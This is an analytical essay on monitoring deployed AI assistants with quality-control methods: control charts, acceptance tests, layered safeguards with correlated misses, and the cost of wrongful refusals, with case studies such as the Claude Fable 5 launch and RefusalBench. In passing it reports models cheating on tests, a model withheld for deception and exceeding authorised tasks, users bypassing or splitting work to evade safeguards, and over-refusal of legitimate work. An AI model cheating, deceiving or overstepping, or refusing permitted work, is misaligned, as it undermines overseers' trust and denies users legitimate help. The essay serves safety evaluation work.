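The chart above assumes perfect grading. If the grader instead had the error rates Anthropic measured for the classifier in Claude Code, missing 17% of bad items and wrongly flagging 0.4% of good ones, the bank would record 0.57% of exchanges as bad on an average day, and about seven in ten of those would be false alarms. If the true rate doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%, the recorded rate would rise only to 0.73%, and the chart would reveal the change on the first day about 22% of the time instead of 85%. Most of this drop comes from the false alarms, because their random variation hides the change in the real cases. For a chart of rare faults, reducing false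 flags can matter more than reducing misses.

Different auditors can report different rates for similar behaviour. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of the successful runs that came with no warning. Earlier audits that he cites found it in 0.3% of the logs from a well-known set of hacking exercises, and in 3.4% of successful runs. These audits covered different models and counted different things, so the figures are not directly comparable. But a bank that changed its grading method halfway through the year could easily see a jump in the measured rate even if its assistant's behaviour stayed the same. It could guard against this by having the grader mark the same few hundred old exchanges every week.

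The UK's AISI found that asking models to grade themselves was unreliable, though it would take little effort. Models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

The formula for the limits also assumes that bad exchanges occur independently. If a shop charges 200 customers twice on the same afternoon, the assistant may make the same mistake 200 times, and the daily count will vary much more than the formula allows. Limits that ignore this cause too many false alarms. Statisticians deal with regular patterns, such as busy Mondays, by predicting each day's figure and charting the difference between the prediction and the result.

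Some charts need no grading. Language models represent a text's meaning as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and researchers have proposed charts that track how the distribution of embeddings changes over time. Such a chart might show that customers have begun to ask about something new, but not whether the assistant is answering them badly.

### When the harm is very rare

Suppose the bank is most worried about the assistant revealing somebody's complete account record to a stranger, and that this happens once in a million exchanges. A sample of 10,000 exchanges a day would contain one case every 100 days on average. The chart would show zero on nearly all days, and would still do so on about 90% of days if the rate rose tenfold. The upper limit would be about 0.3 of a case, so every single case would set off an alarm, whether or not the rate had changed.

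A long run of zeros is weak evidence of safety. If the true rate is r, the chance of finding no case in n exchanges is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million, the bank would therefore have to grade 3 million exchanges without finding a case, which would take 300 days. If the sample was 1% of its traffic, an assistant with a rate of one in a million would expose about one customer a day during that time.

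One remedy is to chart the time between cases. With an average gap of 100 days, the next case will come within 10 days about 10% of the time, so one short gap means little. Two short gaps in a row happen by chance about 1% of the time, but would happen about 40% of the time if the rate rose tenfold. This method gets more information from few cases, but someone is harmed in each one. By the third case in the sample, the assistant would have exposed roughly 300 customers.

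Real cases can be rarer still. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts found four break-ins, roughly one in 120 million, which is too few for a chart of break-ins to have given any warning. All four had the same special cause, the open internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search began with software that looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts.

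It would be better to chart that first step by counting the supposedly sealed tests that contact a public address each day. The count should always be zero, so a single such test would have been worth investigating, even if the model had done no harm.

### Watching for precursors

In the paper by See and colleagues, Drury likewise recommends watching for a shift in a measurement's average when defects are very rare.

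Charting the average of a measurement can reveal a change in the process that counting defects would probably miss. Suppose the measurement follows a bell curve and an item is defective if it lies more than 4.75 standard deviations above the average, which happens about once in a million items. If the average rises by one standard deviation, defects become about 87 times as common, but an inspector who examined 1,000 items would still probably find none. The mean of 25 items has a standard deviation one-fifth that of a single item, so the shift is five times the standard deviation of the mean. A three-sigma chart of the mean would detect it about 98% of the time with the first 25 items.

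The bank could chart something similar, such as the average score that a classifier gives to the assistant's replies, or it could count a milder event that often comes before the serious one. Suppose the assistant opens an account record it does not need in 0.2% of exchanges, and one in 2,000 of those lapses exposes the record to a stranger. The serious harm then happens once in a million exchanges, but the lapses are common enough for the chart described earlier, and the bank would probably detect a doubling by the next morning.

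Milder failures seem to be much more common than serious ones. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model rated 121 of them as severe and 2,841 as minor or negligible. Random variation would typically change a count of 121 by about 9% but a count of 2,841 by only about 2%, so a real change can be detected sooner in the milder cases. The complaints are unverified, and people choose what to post, so the true ratio could be quite different.

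All of this depends on a stable link between the precursor and the harm. If the bank taught its assistant to open fewer unnecessary records, but one in 200 of the remaining lapses now led to a disclosure, the chart would improve while customers became less safe. The inference about defects also assumes that measurements follow a bell curve, which Shewhart found they seldom do, and it depends on the curve's extreme tail, where the data are thinnest. Drury adds that manufacturers often misuse these methods.

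### The cost of a thousand charts

A single chart for the whole assistant would hide problems with one type of request. Refunds might account for 500 of the 10,000 graded exchanges, with one bad refund exchange a day. If that number doubled, the total number of bad exchanges would rise from 20 to 21 a day on average, which is too small a change to notice. The bank therefore has reason to keep separate charts for refunds, lost cards and address changes, and perhaps for each language and model version.

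Each additional chart adds false alarms. If nothing has changed and the daily figures follow the bell curve, a point will fall outside three-sigma limits about once in 370 days. With 1,000 charts, that makes about 2.7 false alarms a day. The bank could widen the limits to four sigma, which would reduce false alarms to about one every 16 days. But in the original example, the chance of detecting a doubling on the first day would drop from 85% to about 65%.

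Critics have long doubted whether control charts suit work that does not repeat, such as research or software design. A refund request resembles thousands of others, so a chart of refunds makes sense. An agent that works on a different programming project for each user is harder to treat as one process, and splitting its work into comparable groups may leave too few cases in each to chart.

### Shingo's quarrel with the control chart

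Shingo agreed with Shewhart's followers that inspection should correct the process, but he wanted his own system to replace their charts. Grout and Downs describe his three complaints: charts rely on samples, so they let some defects through; they are used to hold defects at the current level rather than to eliminate them; and they lead to corrections too slowly.

The first complaint has less force for AI than for factories, because software can read every exchange. The second is more serious. With an average of 0.2%, the bank's chart could go years without an alarm while the assistant mishandled 20 of the graded exchanges every day. Defenders of charts would rightly answer that the lack of alarms shows that the 20 come from ordinary causes and that managers must change the process to reduce them, but managers can easily ignore a chart that raises no alarm.

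Grout and Downs doubt that faster feedback alone makes anyone act sooner. They conclude that whether control charts or Shingo's checks work better depends on the type of defect. When defects come from variation in something measurable, control charts work better. A pass/fail check doesn't record how close each item came to failing, so a slow drift stays hidden until items begin to fail. When an item can only be right or wrong, they regard Shingo's checks on finished work as a special case of control charts in which every item is inspected.

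They recommend using source inspection together with charts, so that a special cause does not return once it has been found. Suppose the number of bad refunds on the bank's chart jumps one Thursday, and staff discover a fault nobody had thought of, which is that the assistant has been reading receipts in euros as if they were in pounds. They could just correct the assistant's instructions, but it would be safer to also add a software gate that compares the currency on the receipt with the currency of the charge before the refund tool runs.

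Even a chart that detects a fault very quickly doesn't protect the customers whose cases reveal it. The bank can apologise and pay the customer after a wrong refund, but it also needs a safeguard that acts beforehand to prevent harms it cannot repair.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole model

Developers also inspect a model before anyone uses it. This resembles a method for which Shewhart's colleagues Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed a statistical basis. An inspector takes a sample from a batch of goods and accepts the whole batch if the sample has no more than a preset number of defects. When a company decides whether to release a model, the batch corresponds to everything the model will later write or do.

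In September 2026, OpenAI rejected such a batch. Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which later cheated least in Gray Swan's test. Supporters of the third view would expect this result if OpenAI used the failed tests to correct its training, but Gray Swan's test can't confirm that because it is a different test.

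Acceptance tests, like charts, have difficulty detecting rare harms. Suppose a developer sets 3,000 tasks and accepts a model only if it commits no severe violation. A model that commits one in every 1,000 tasks would pass about 5% of the time, but one that commits one in every million would pass 99.7% of the time. Developers can get around this by designing the test to provoke violations more often than normal use does, as Anthropic did with its weakened sandbox. With rates as far apart as 39% and 3.1%, a few dozen runs are usually enough to tell two models apart, but nobody knows how to convert those rates into the rate a customer would experience.

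Factory inspectors also know in advance how many defects are too many, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that AI developers often do not say what their limits are. He agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 did not reach the company's second threshold for biological risk, but asks what result would have. He thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, mostly with good results, and he doubts this method will give warning before a model makes a sudden leap. The alignment rating is also a matter of judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the rating for risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because incidents in its security tests had made the company less certain, and Anthropic released the model with that rating.

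## Which failures each check can see, and whether combining them helps

A bank that doubts any single safeguard can use several. The fourth view is that checks at different stages catch failures the others miss, so a harmful output has to get past all of them. Engineers call this defence in depth and often picture the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes line up. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), no single technique guarantees enough safety, so AI systems need several protections and should stay safe when some of them fail. The paper also considers whether the techniques would fail independently.

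There is good evidence that different checks can catch different failures. Whether they also miss different cases depends heavily on how they work and what inputs they receive.

### What each check has to go on

| What the check reads | A failure it can catch | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | A customer tells the assistant to ignore the bank's rules | The assistant answers an innocent question with somebody else's balance |
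| The response | The reply contains a stranger's account number | The reply is "Yes, that's right", and the question was whether a neighbour is overdrawn |
| Prompt and response together | The reply confirms the neighbour's overdraft | The reply is accurate, but the person asking is using the customer's log-in |
| A planned action | The assistant tries to refund more than the shop charged | The assistant promises a refund and never issues it |
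| A month of one account's activity | The customer claims £100 every day | The same person spreads the claims over ten accounts |

Anthropic's exchange classifier reads both the customer's prompt and the model's response, because a prompt filter or response scan alone has to infer the other half. Even reading both may not settle whether a disclosure is proper. *NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) describes an assistant that holds someone's medical and insurance records. It may need to give policy details to an insurance agent handling a claim, but it shouldn't give that agent information meant for the doctor. Both kinds of information look sensitive, so a scan for sensitive words can't tell which disclosure is proper. The check also needs to identify the recipient, which the bank would do through its log-in system rather than from the text.

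Giving a check more information can make it worse. Anthropic tried several versions of the classifier that approves actions in Claude Code and chose one that reads the agent's tool calls and the user's messages. A version that also read the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls did worse on the test of unauthorised actions. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The chosen version still can't tell, when the agent cancels a job that the user never named, whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

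Anthropic added a separate check for text that the action classifier never reads. It scans files and web pages before they reach the agent and attaches a warning to anything that looks like a hidden instruction. To succeed, such an instruction now has to get past the scan and then lead the agent to an action that looks harmless to the classifier. This is a convincing case for combining checks because the two read different things, but Anthropic does not report how often both fail together.

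### A prompt gate with a second look

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured the effect of adding a review of responses to a gate on prompts. They used the same model, Jev, for both. Jev answers a question written by the developer, such as whether a text is harmful, with a probability. They tested it as a guard for a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 970 prompts. The test sets label 720 of these as harmful and 250 as safe, though many of the safe ones sound alarming.

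The simple gate blocked every prompt that Jev scored at 0.5 or higher. The tiered version blocked prompts only at 0.9 or higher, and let the model answer anything below 0.3 without further checks. For prompts in between, it let the model write a response, then blocked that response if Jev scored it at 0.5 or higher.

| Set-up | Harmful-labelled prompts answered | Safe prompts refused | Responses reviewed |
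|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 of 720 (73.2%) | 3 of 250 (1.2%) | 0 |
| Prompt gate at 0.5 | 17 (2.4%) | 27 (10.8%) | 0 |
| Tiers, without the review | 47 (6.5%) | 4 (1.6%) | 0 |
| Tiers, with the review | 40 (5.6%) | 10 (4.0%) | 79 |
| Prompt gate at 0.765 | 33 (4.6%) | 10 (4.0%) | 0 |

The tiers refused far fewer safe prompts than the gate at 0.5 because their blocking threshold was higher, as the row without the review shows. Adding the review raised refusals of safe prompts from 1.6% to 4.0% and stopped seven more answers to harmful-labelled prompts.

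The reviewer was also poor at telling responses to harmful-labelled prompts from responses to safe ones. It blocked 7 of the 36 it read in the first group (19%) and 6 of the 43 in the second (14%). However, some of the responses it let through in the first group may have been harmless. One of the researchers read 40 responses to harmful-labelled prompts from the unfiltered model and judged six of them safe.

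Reviewing the response can prevent an unnecessary block. Jev scored the prompt "What is suicide?" at 0.59, so the simple gate blocked it, but the tiered version delivered the response, which scored only 0.03. However, this reviewer lacked context because it never saw the prompts. When a user asked how to stage a massacre for a TV show, the gate let the question through, but the reviewer blocked the response, which scored 0.64.

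Of the 40 harmful-labelled prompts that the tiered version answered, 29 had passed the review. The other 11 had scored below 0.3, so nobody reviewed their answers. See's second inspection had the same weakness because it covered only doubtful parts.

The bottom row of the table gives a fairer comparison, because the gate and the tiers refused equally many safe prompts. A single gate with a better threshold answered fewer harmful prompts than the tiers did and needed no review. After Cognetti and Krishnamachari retuned the tiers as well, the tiers answered 3.9% of the harmful-labelled prompts, about five prompts fewer than the retuned gate. But they had chosen these thresholds on the same prompts they tested on. When they tuned on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest, the gate and the tiers each answered 2.8% of the harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of the safe ones, and the tuned tiers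 reviewed nothing.

This is weak evidence against output inspection in general. The guarded model was tiny by current standards, benchmark prompts differ from real traffic, and a reviewer that also read the prompt might have done much better. The researchers also counted any response without a typical refusal phrase as an answer, even if it gave no real help. But the experiment shows that an operator should compare adding a second check with retuning the first.

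### Harm spread over many exchanges

Some harm is visible only across many exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio that used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude handled about 2.36 million messages for more than 4,700 invented personas, who talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and neither the deception nor how the apps made money was visible in a single exchange.

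Other users divided up their work. A buyer who supplied Russian defence customers asked for price quotes and supplier searches, each of them routine. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian spyware developer, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into smaller tasks and spread them over later sessions.

A caller could do something similar to the bank, asking in turn which branch a neighbour uses, whether she has a mortgage and when her salary arrives. Das and Fioretto propose a filter that follows the whole conversation. It reads the model's activations at each turn and tracks their total drift towards a pattern associated with privacy violations, so several small steps can raise an alarm even if none would alone. The filter follows only one conversation, so the bank would still need stored records to connect chats from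 different days or accounts.

Reviewing activity over a longer period still doesn't reveal what people intend. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with state institutions that it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts in biology. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm as well as benefit. Anthropic describes five biology cases in detail and does not claim that the scientists meant harm. It concludes that a classifier alone cannot allow the good uses and block the bad ones in such technical fields. Developers would also need to know who the user is and which institution the work is for, and to keep enough data to detect misuse.

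In one of these cases, a blocking check and an investigation worked well together. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus spread more easily. Such research can also help develop vaccines, but the application said the work would take place at a military institute. Investigators followed up and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. A search of stored conversations might have missed the platform, because the platform used a service that retains no data. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

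Like any monitoring, reviewing activity over a longer period catches problems late. By the time Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, the dating apps had already reached those 25,000 people.

### The arithmetic of combined checks

Suppose one check misses a share m₁ of bad items and another misses a share m₂. If the misses are independent, both checks miss a share m₁m₂, so two checks that each miss 10% jointly miss 1%. This calculation is the usual argument for adding layers, but misses often coincide. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact rate for two checks that read the same input:

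joint miss = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where r is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if they are independent, and reaches 1 only if the two checks miss exactly the same items. If both checks miss 10% and r is 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

Out of 1,000 bad items, the first check would let through 100. An independent second check would stop 90 of these, but the correlated one stops only 45. The correlated check may still be well worth adding, and Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that positive correlation shrinks the benefit of a second check without removing it. But a bank that wrongly assumed the checks were independent would expect 10 bad items to get through, when 55 would.

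A second check also wrongly flags some good items, and the effect of these mistakes depends on how the operator combines the two verdicts. Suppose the bank adds a second fraud check to the earlier one, which misses 20% of frauds and wrongly blocks 5% of honest requests, and that the second is equally accurate and independent of the first. In a week with 20 frauds and 980 honest requests, the average results would be as follows.

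| Rule | Miss rate | False rejection rate | Frauds paid | Honest requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 20% | 5% | 4 | 49 |
| Block if either check objects | 4% | 9.75% | 0.8 | 96 |
| Block only if both object | 36% | 0.25% | 7.2 | 2.5 |

Adding a second check can make a system more or less cautious, depending on how the two are combined. Blocking when either check raises a flag stops most of the remaining fraud but turns away almost twice as many honest customers. Blocking only when both do turns away fewer honest customers but lets more fraud through. Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action only when both of its stages flag it, which is why the second stage reduced false rejections and increased misses.

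Correlation between the two checks' errors weakens both effects. If r were 0.5 for both kinds of error, blocking whenever either check flags a request would miss 12% of frauds and wrongly block 7.4% of honest requests.

These formulas assume that the checks don't affect each other, which is not always true. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around an older open-weight model. They calculated from each safeguard's individual results that the full set would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. Two of the safeguards change the input that the model and the rest of the system receive, one by adding an instruction that encourages refusals and the other by changing some of the characters. These changes may explain the gap.

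### Which checks fail together

r varies widely between pairs of checks. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five checks on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of them harmful enough to block. Four were language models acting as judges, and the fifth was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of an action.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. Together they missed 5.2%, almost five times the 1.1% that independence would predict, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43 between their misses. The rules missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the rules and one of these judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%. Using judges from different companies did little to help, since a model from DeepSeek tended to miss the same actions as the others.

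A check's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added. Yang extended the rules with a pack for cloud services, which reduced their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The pack stopped nothing that a group of three judges had missed, because the judges were already catching those cases. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions, yet it stopped two or three that had got past each group of three judges. Depending on which three judges Yang started with, they let through between 19 and 32 harmful actions. The original rules stopped 17 to 28 of these, and a fourth judge stopped between none and 13. (The figures in this paragraph count a request for human review as a miss.)

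How to count such requests matters because many systems rely on a person as the last check. One judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4% if every referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if none does. If the reviewers refused only 13.6% of the referred actions, the rate at which testers in Anthropic's experiment refused dangerous commands, the miss rate would be 8.7%. People who see only suspicious actions would probably do better, but the operator needs to measure whether they do.

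Yang's results may overstate how well the rules work. Developers had tuned the rules on one of the three sets of test actions and patched them after seeing another. On the third set, which covered areas the rules did not target, such as cloud services, the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions. A check that misses half of harmful actions can only halve the number that another check lets through, even if the two fail independently. On another team's set of commands, every check missed most of the harmful cases, and the failures of the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

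The overlap between language models is better established. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families answer questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges that would give as much information as k correlated ones is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

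which for nine judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. However many similar judges an operator added, the number could never exceed 1/r, or about 2.6. On one set of questions, the majority vote of all nine was right 77.7% of the time, while the best single model was right 84.2% of the time.

These questions were not about safety, and a majority vote differs from blocking when any check objects. But the reliability of a system that blocks on any objection depends on how often all its checks are wrong at once. On Kohli's main set, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

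### Why misses coincide

Two checks can fail together without having anything in common, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose a tenth of all frauds are cleverly disguised, and each check misses 73% of these and 3% of the rest. Each check then misses 10% overall (0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9 × 0.03). Even if their misses are independent within each group, both checks miss 5.4% of all frauds (0.1 × 0.73² + 0.9 × 0.03²), which is close to the figure for a correlation of 0.5.

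Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Knight and Leveson tested programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

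Researchers disagree about how much of the overlap between AI checks comes from hard cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute 71% of the correlation between most of their safeguards to difficulty. Yang's estimates for pairs of judges range from 32% to 62%, and Kohli finds that difficulty explains only about 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main set of questions. These estimates may differ largely because the researchers measured difficulty differently. Kohli used disagreement among 100 people, while Yang used the errors of the other checks. If language models share a weakness that people don't have, only Yang's method will count it as difficulty. Neither method can show how much the overlap would fall if the checks were built differently.

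Some of the overlap probably comes from the models themselves, because developers train them by similar methods and on much of the same public text. Kohli cites a study of more than 350 language models, which agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Two checks that use the same model are likely to overlap even more. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment, Jev reviewed responses only for prompts it had already found hard to classify, so it's not surprising that the review added little.

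Checks that read the same record also tend to fail together, so *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) recommends giving them different sources of evidence instead of adding more checks. The bank, for example, could have one check read the conversation and another compare the refund with the card company's record of what the shop charged. A confusing conversation might mislead the first check, but it wouldn't change the card company's record. A second language model that read the same conversation would probably add less, even if it were more accurate on its own.

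To learn how well a particular pair of checks works together, the bank would have to run both on the same harmful cases and count those that both miss. This takes many cases. Yang's joint miss rate of 1.3% is based on only seven actions that both checks missed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. At 20 frauds a week, the bank would need 28 weeks to collect as many harmful cases as Yang used.

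## What wrongly refusing legitimate requests costs

Almost any check that stops bad requests also stops some good ones, so an operator has to decide how many wrongful refusals a check is worth. Deming's cost rule for inspection applies to a simpler version of this decision, in which a factory chooses whether to test the parts it buys.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule, which comes from *Out of the Crisis*. Let p be the share of incoming parts that are defective, k₁ the cost of inspecting one part, and k₂ the cost of repairing a finished product because a defective part went into it. The factory also pays k to replace each defective part, whenever it finds the defect. Inspecting everything therefore costs k₁ + pk per part on average, and inspecting nothing costs p(k₂ + k). The replacement cost cancels out, and inspection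 is cheaper when

p > k₁/k₂.

Following the rule never means inspecting half of the parts, because each part is equally likely to be defective. If inspecting one saves money on average, inspecting them all saves more.

In Deming's example, a television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost $0.30 and a repair cost $30, so testing would pay only if more than 1% of circuits were defective, but just 0.015% were. Each test saved less than half a cent in repairs on average, and with 60 circuits in a set, the company wasted about $17.73 per television. In Deming's other example, a department store should have checked every transaction. Checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking would pay if more than 0.05% of transactions contained mistakes, and 0.1% did.

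These results depend on a stable defect rate, a test that is never wrong, and a defect that the company can repair. A factory that follows the rule and stops sorting its parts still has to sample enough of them to know that the defect rate hasn't changed. Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology at a manufacturer, applied the rule to several real cases and found that it matched what factories did. In several of these, full inspection remained necessary indefinitely, though Deming had hoped to end it.

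### Adding the cost of false alarms

Checks on AI systems do make mistakes, so the rule needs two more terms. Suppose a check catches a share d of bad items and wrongly rejects a share f of good ones, at a cost of c each, and let k₂ now stand for the harm done by a bad item that gets through. Without the check, the average cost per item is pk₂. With it, the cost is

k₁ + (1 − p)fc + p(1 − d)k₂.

When bad items are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, and the check pays for itself if p is greater than about

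(k₁ + fc)/(dk₂).

With a perfect check (d = 1 and f = 0), this is Deming's rule again.

Suppose the bank's check costs $0.0001 per exchange, catches 90% of replies that leak a customer's record, and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the others. Suppose also that a wrongful refusal costs $1 in lost time and goodwill, and a leak costs $10,000. The check then saves money if the leak rate is above a threshold of 0.0006/9,000, or about 7 in 100 million. Wrongful refusals cost $0.0005 per exchange, five times as much as running the check, so the bank could save more by reducing them than by making the check cheaper to run.

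If the assistant leaks a record once in a million exchanges, the check is well worth having. Over a million exchanges, it prevents $9,000 of harm on average. It costs $100 to run and wrongly refuses 500 requests, at $1 each. It would break even if each wrongful refusal cost $17.80. If refusals mostly affected customers stranded abroad with a blocked card, at $100 each, the bank would be better off without the check.

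### Where the rule breaks down

Most of Deming's assumptions don't hold for AI systems. The rate of harmful requests is unlikely to stay constant, because users change their behaviour and developers replace their models. The detection rate also varies, as it did in tests of Claude Code's classifier. And developers don't have to choose between inspecting everything and inspecting nothing, since a two-stage cascade runs its more compute-intensive check on only a few exchanges.

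The hardest assumption to replace is that the company can repair the defect. A television costs $30 to fix, but nobody can name a sensible price for helping someone build a biological weapon. If k₂ were $100 billion, the threshold would be below one in a trillion, even if every wrongful refusal cost $100. Nobody can estimate the rate of such harm that precisely, so the formula could justify blocking almost any topic where a catastrophe is conceivable.

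That conclusion is premature because k₂ should include only the harm that the check prevents. If an attacker can get the same help from another model, blocking the request prevents little harm. Wrongful refusals can also do far more harm than irritating a customer. As Anthropic points out, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocked all work on toxins could delay the next such drug and harm the patients who need it.

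Deming's television maker also paid for both the tests and the repairs, whereas with AI, a wrongful refusal mostly harms the user, misuse may mostly harm strangers, and the provider bears part of the harm in each case. A provider that minimises only its own losses could make its checks too strict or too lenient.

### A million exchanges

Suppose 100 of every million exchanges are harmful. A check that detects 90% of them flags 90 and misses 10. If it also wrongly flags 0.05% of the other 999,900, it produces 500 false flags, and only about 15% of its flags are right. If it wrongly flags 0.38%, it produces 3,800 false flags, and about 2% of its flags are right. These rates are similar to the refusal figures that Anthropic reported for its constitutional classifiers in 2026 and 2025. At five minutes per flag, staff would need about 49 hours to review the flags at the lower rate and 324 hours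 at the higher one.

A stricter setting may still be worth it if it catches more harm. Suppose the setting with 3,800 false flags also raised detection from 90% to 95%. At the bank's costs, it would prevent another $50,000 of harm and add $3,300 in costs from wrongful refusals. But if only one exchange in a million were harmful, the same change would prevent $500 of harm on average and still cost $3,300. The check could then be worth having, but only at the less strict setting.

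The average rate of wrongful refusals can differ greatly from the rate for a particular group. If 5,000 of the million exchanges were about biology and accounted for 450 of the 500 false flags, the overall rate would still be 0.05%, but people asking about biology would be wrongly refused 9% of the time.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same model as Mythos 5, with classifiers added for public use. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. The same happened with suspected distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively to release the model quickly, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Dianne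 Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the diverted requests could include some legitimate scientific and security work.

Complaints about the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 followed within days. The security researcher Matt Suiche told TechCrunch that a request to write secure code counted as cybersecurity work and led to a downgrade (*Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) shows the same happening with basic questions about cancer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports a downgrade for asking "What is protein?", though the question worked normally by the time the article appeared.

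Outside testers found the refusals concentrated in a few subjects. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Both results are compatible with Anthropic's figure of under 5%, since most people's sessions involve neither subject.

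The fiercest protest was over Anthropic's planned safeguard to make Fable's answers subtly worse for people who seemed to be developing frontier language models, without telling them. Critics objected that academics would be unable to trust their own tests of the model. Fortune (2026) reports that the backlash began within hours of the release, and by the next evening Anthropic had promised to send such requests to Opus openly. Hiding a downgrade makes it more harmful, because users who don't know about it may rely on a bad answer instead of trying another model.

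Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable did not return until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's own tests had shown that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Blocking the technique therefore prevented little harm directly, though programmers may have preferred the extra false alarms to a longer suspension.

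Anthropic also explained that many of the wrongful flags were deliberate. It sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the boundary still can't reach anything dangerous. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5. A more accurate classifier can remove mistakes without weakening protection, but narrowing the margin gives up some protection unless the classifier also improves.

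Anthropic later relaxed the safeguards. It reduced biology diversions by about 85% in August, and in September its *Made with Fable 5.1* promised Claude Code users about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of that drop came from a rule change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, the activity that had led to the export controls in June. Requests for penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) still went to an Opus model. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

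Anthropic's current help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, also covers the newer Fable 5.2. It tells people doing routine cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates and advises against using Fable for professional biology research.

### How often models refuse legitimate work

Complaints show that wrongful refusals happen, but not how often. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured refusals in protein design a month before Fable 5 came out. They wrote 47 tasks in three versions each, changing only the target protein. In one task, the harmless version is a request for a molecule that binds to a human protein, and the riskiest is a request for one that binds to a bacterial toxin. They ran each version five times on each of 19 models.

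The models refused 20.0% of the harmless requests on average, but individual models ranged from 0% to 91.5%. GPT-5.5 refused harmless requests slightly more often than moderately risky ones (57.9% versus 51.9%). Refusal rates also varied by task, with Anthropic's four models refusing 10.1% of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of those to design an enzyme.

A low refusal rate can mean that a model has no effective safeguards, so Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any model should refuse.

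| Model | Harmless requests refused | Riskiest research requests refused | Clearly harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
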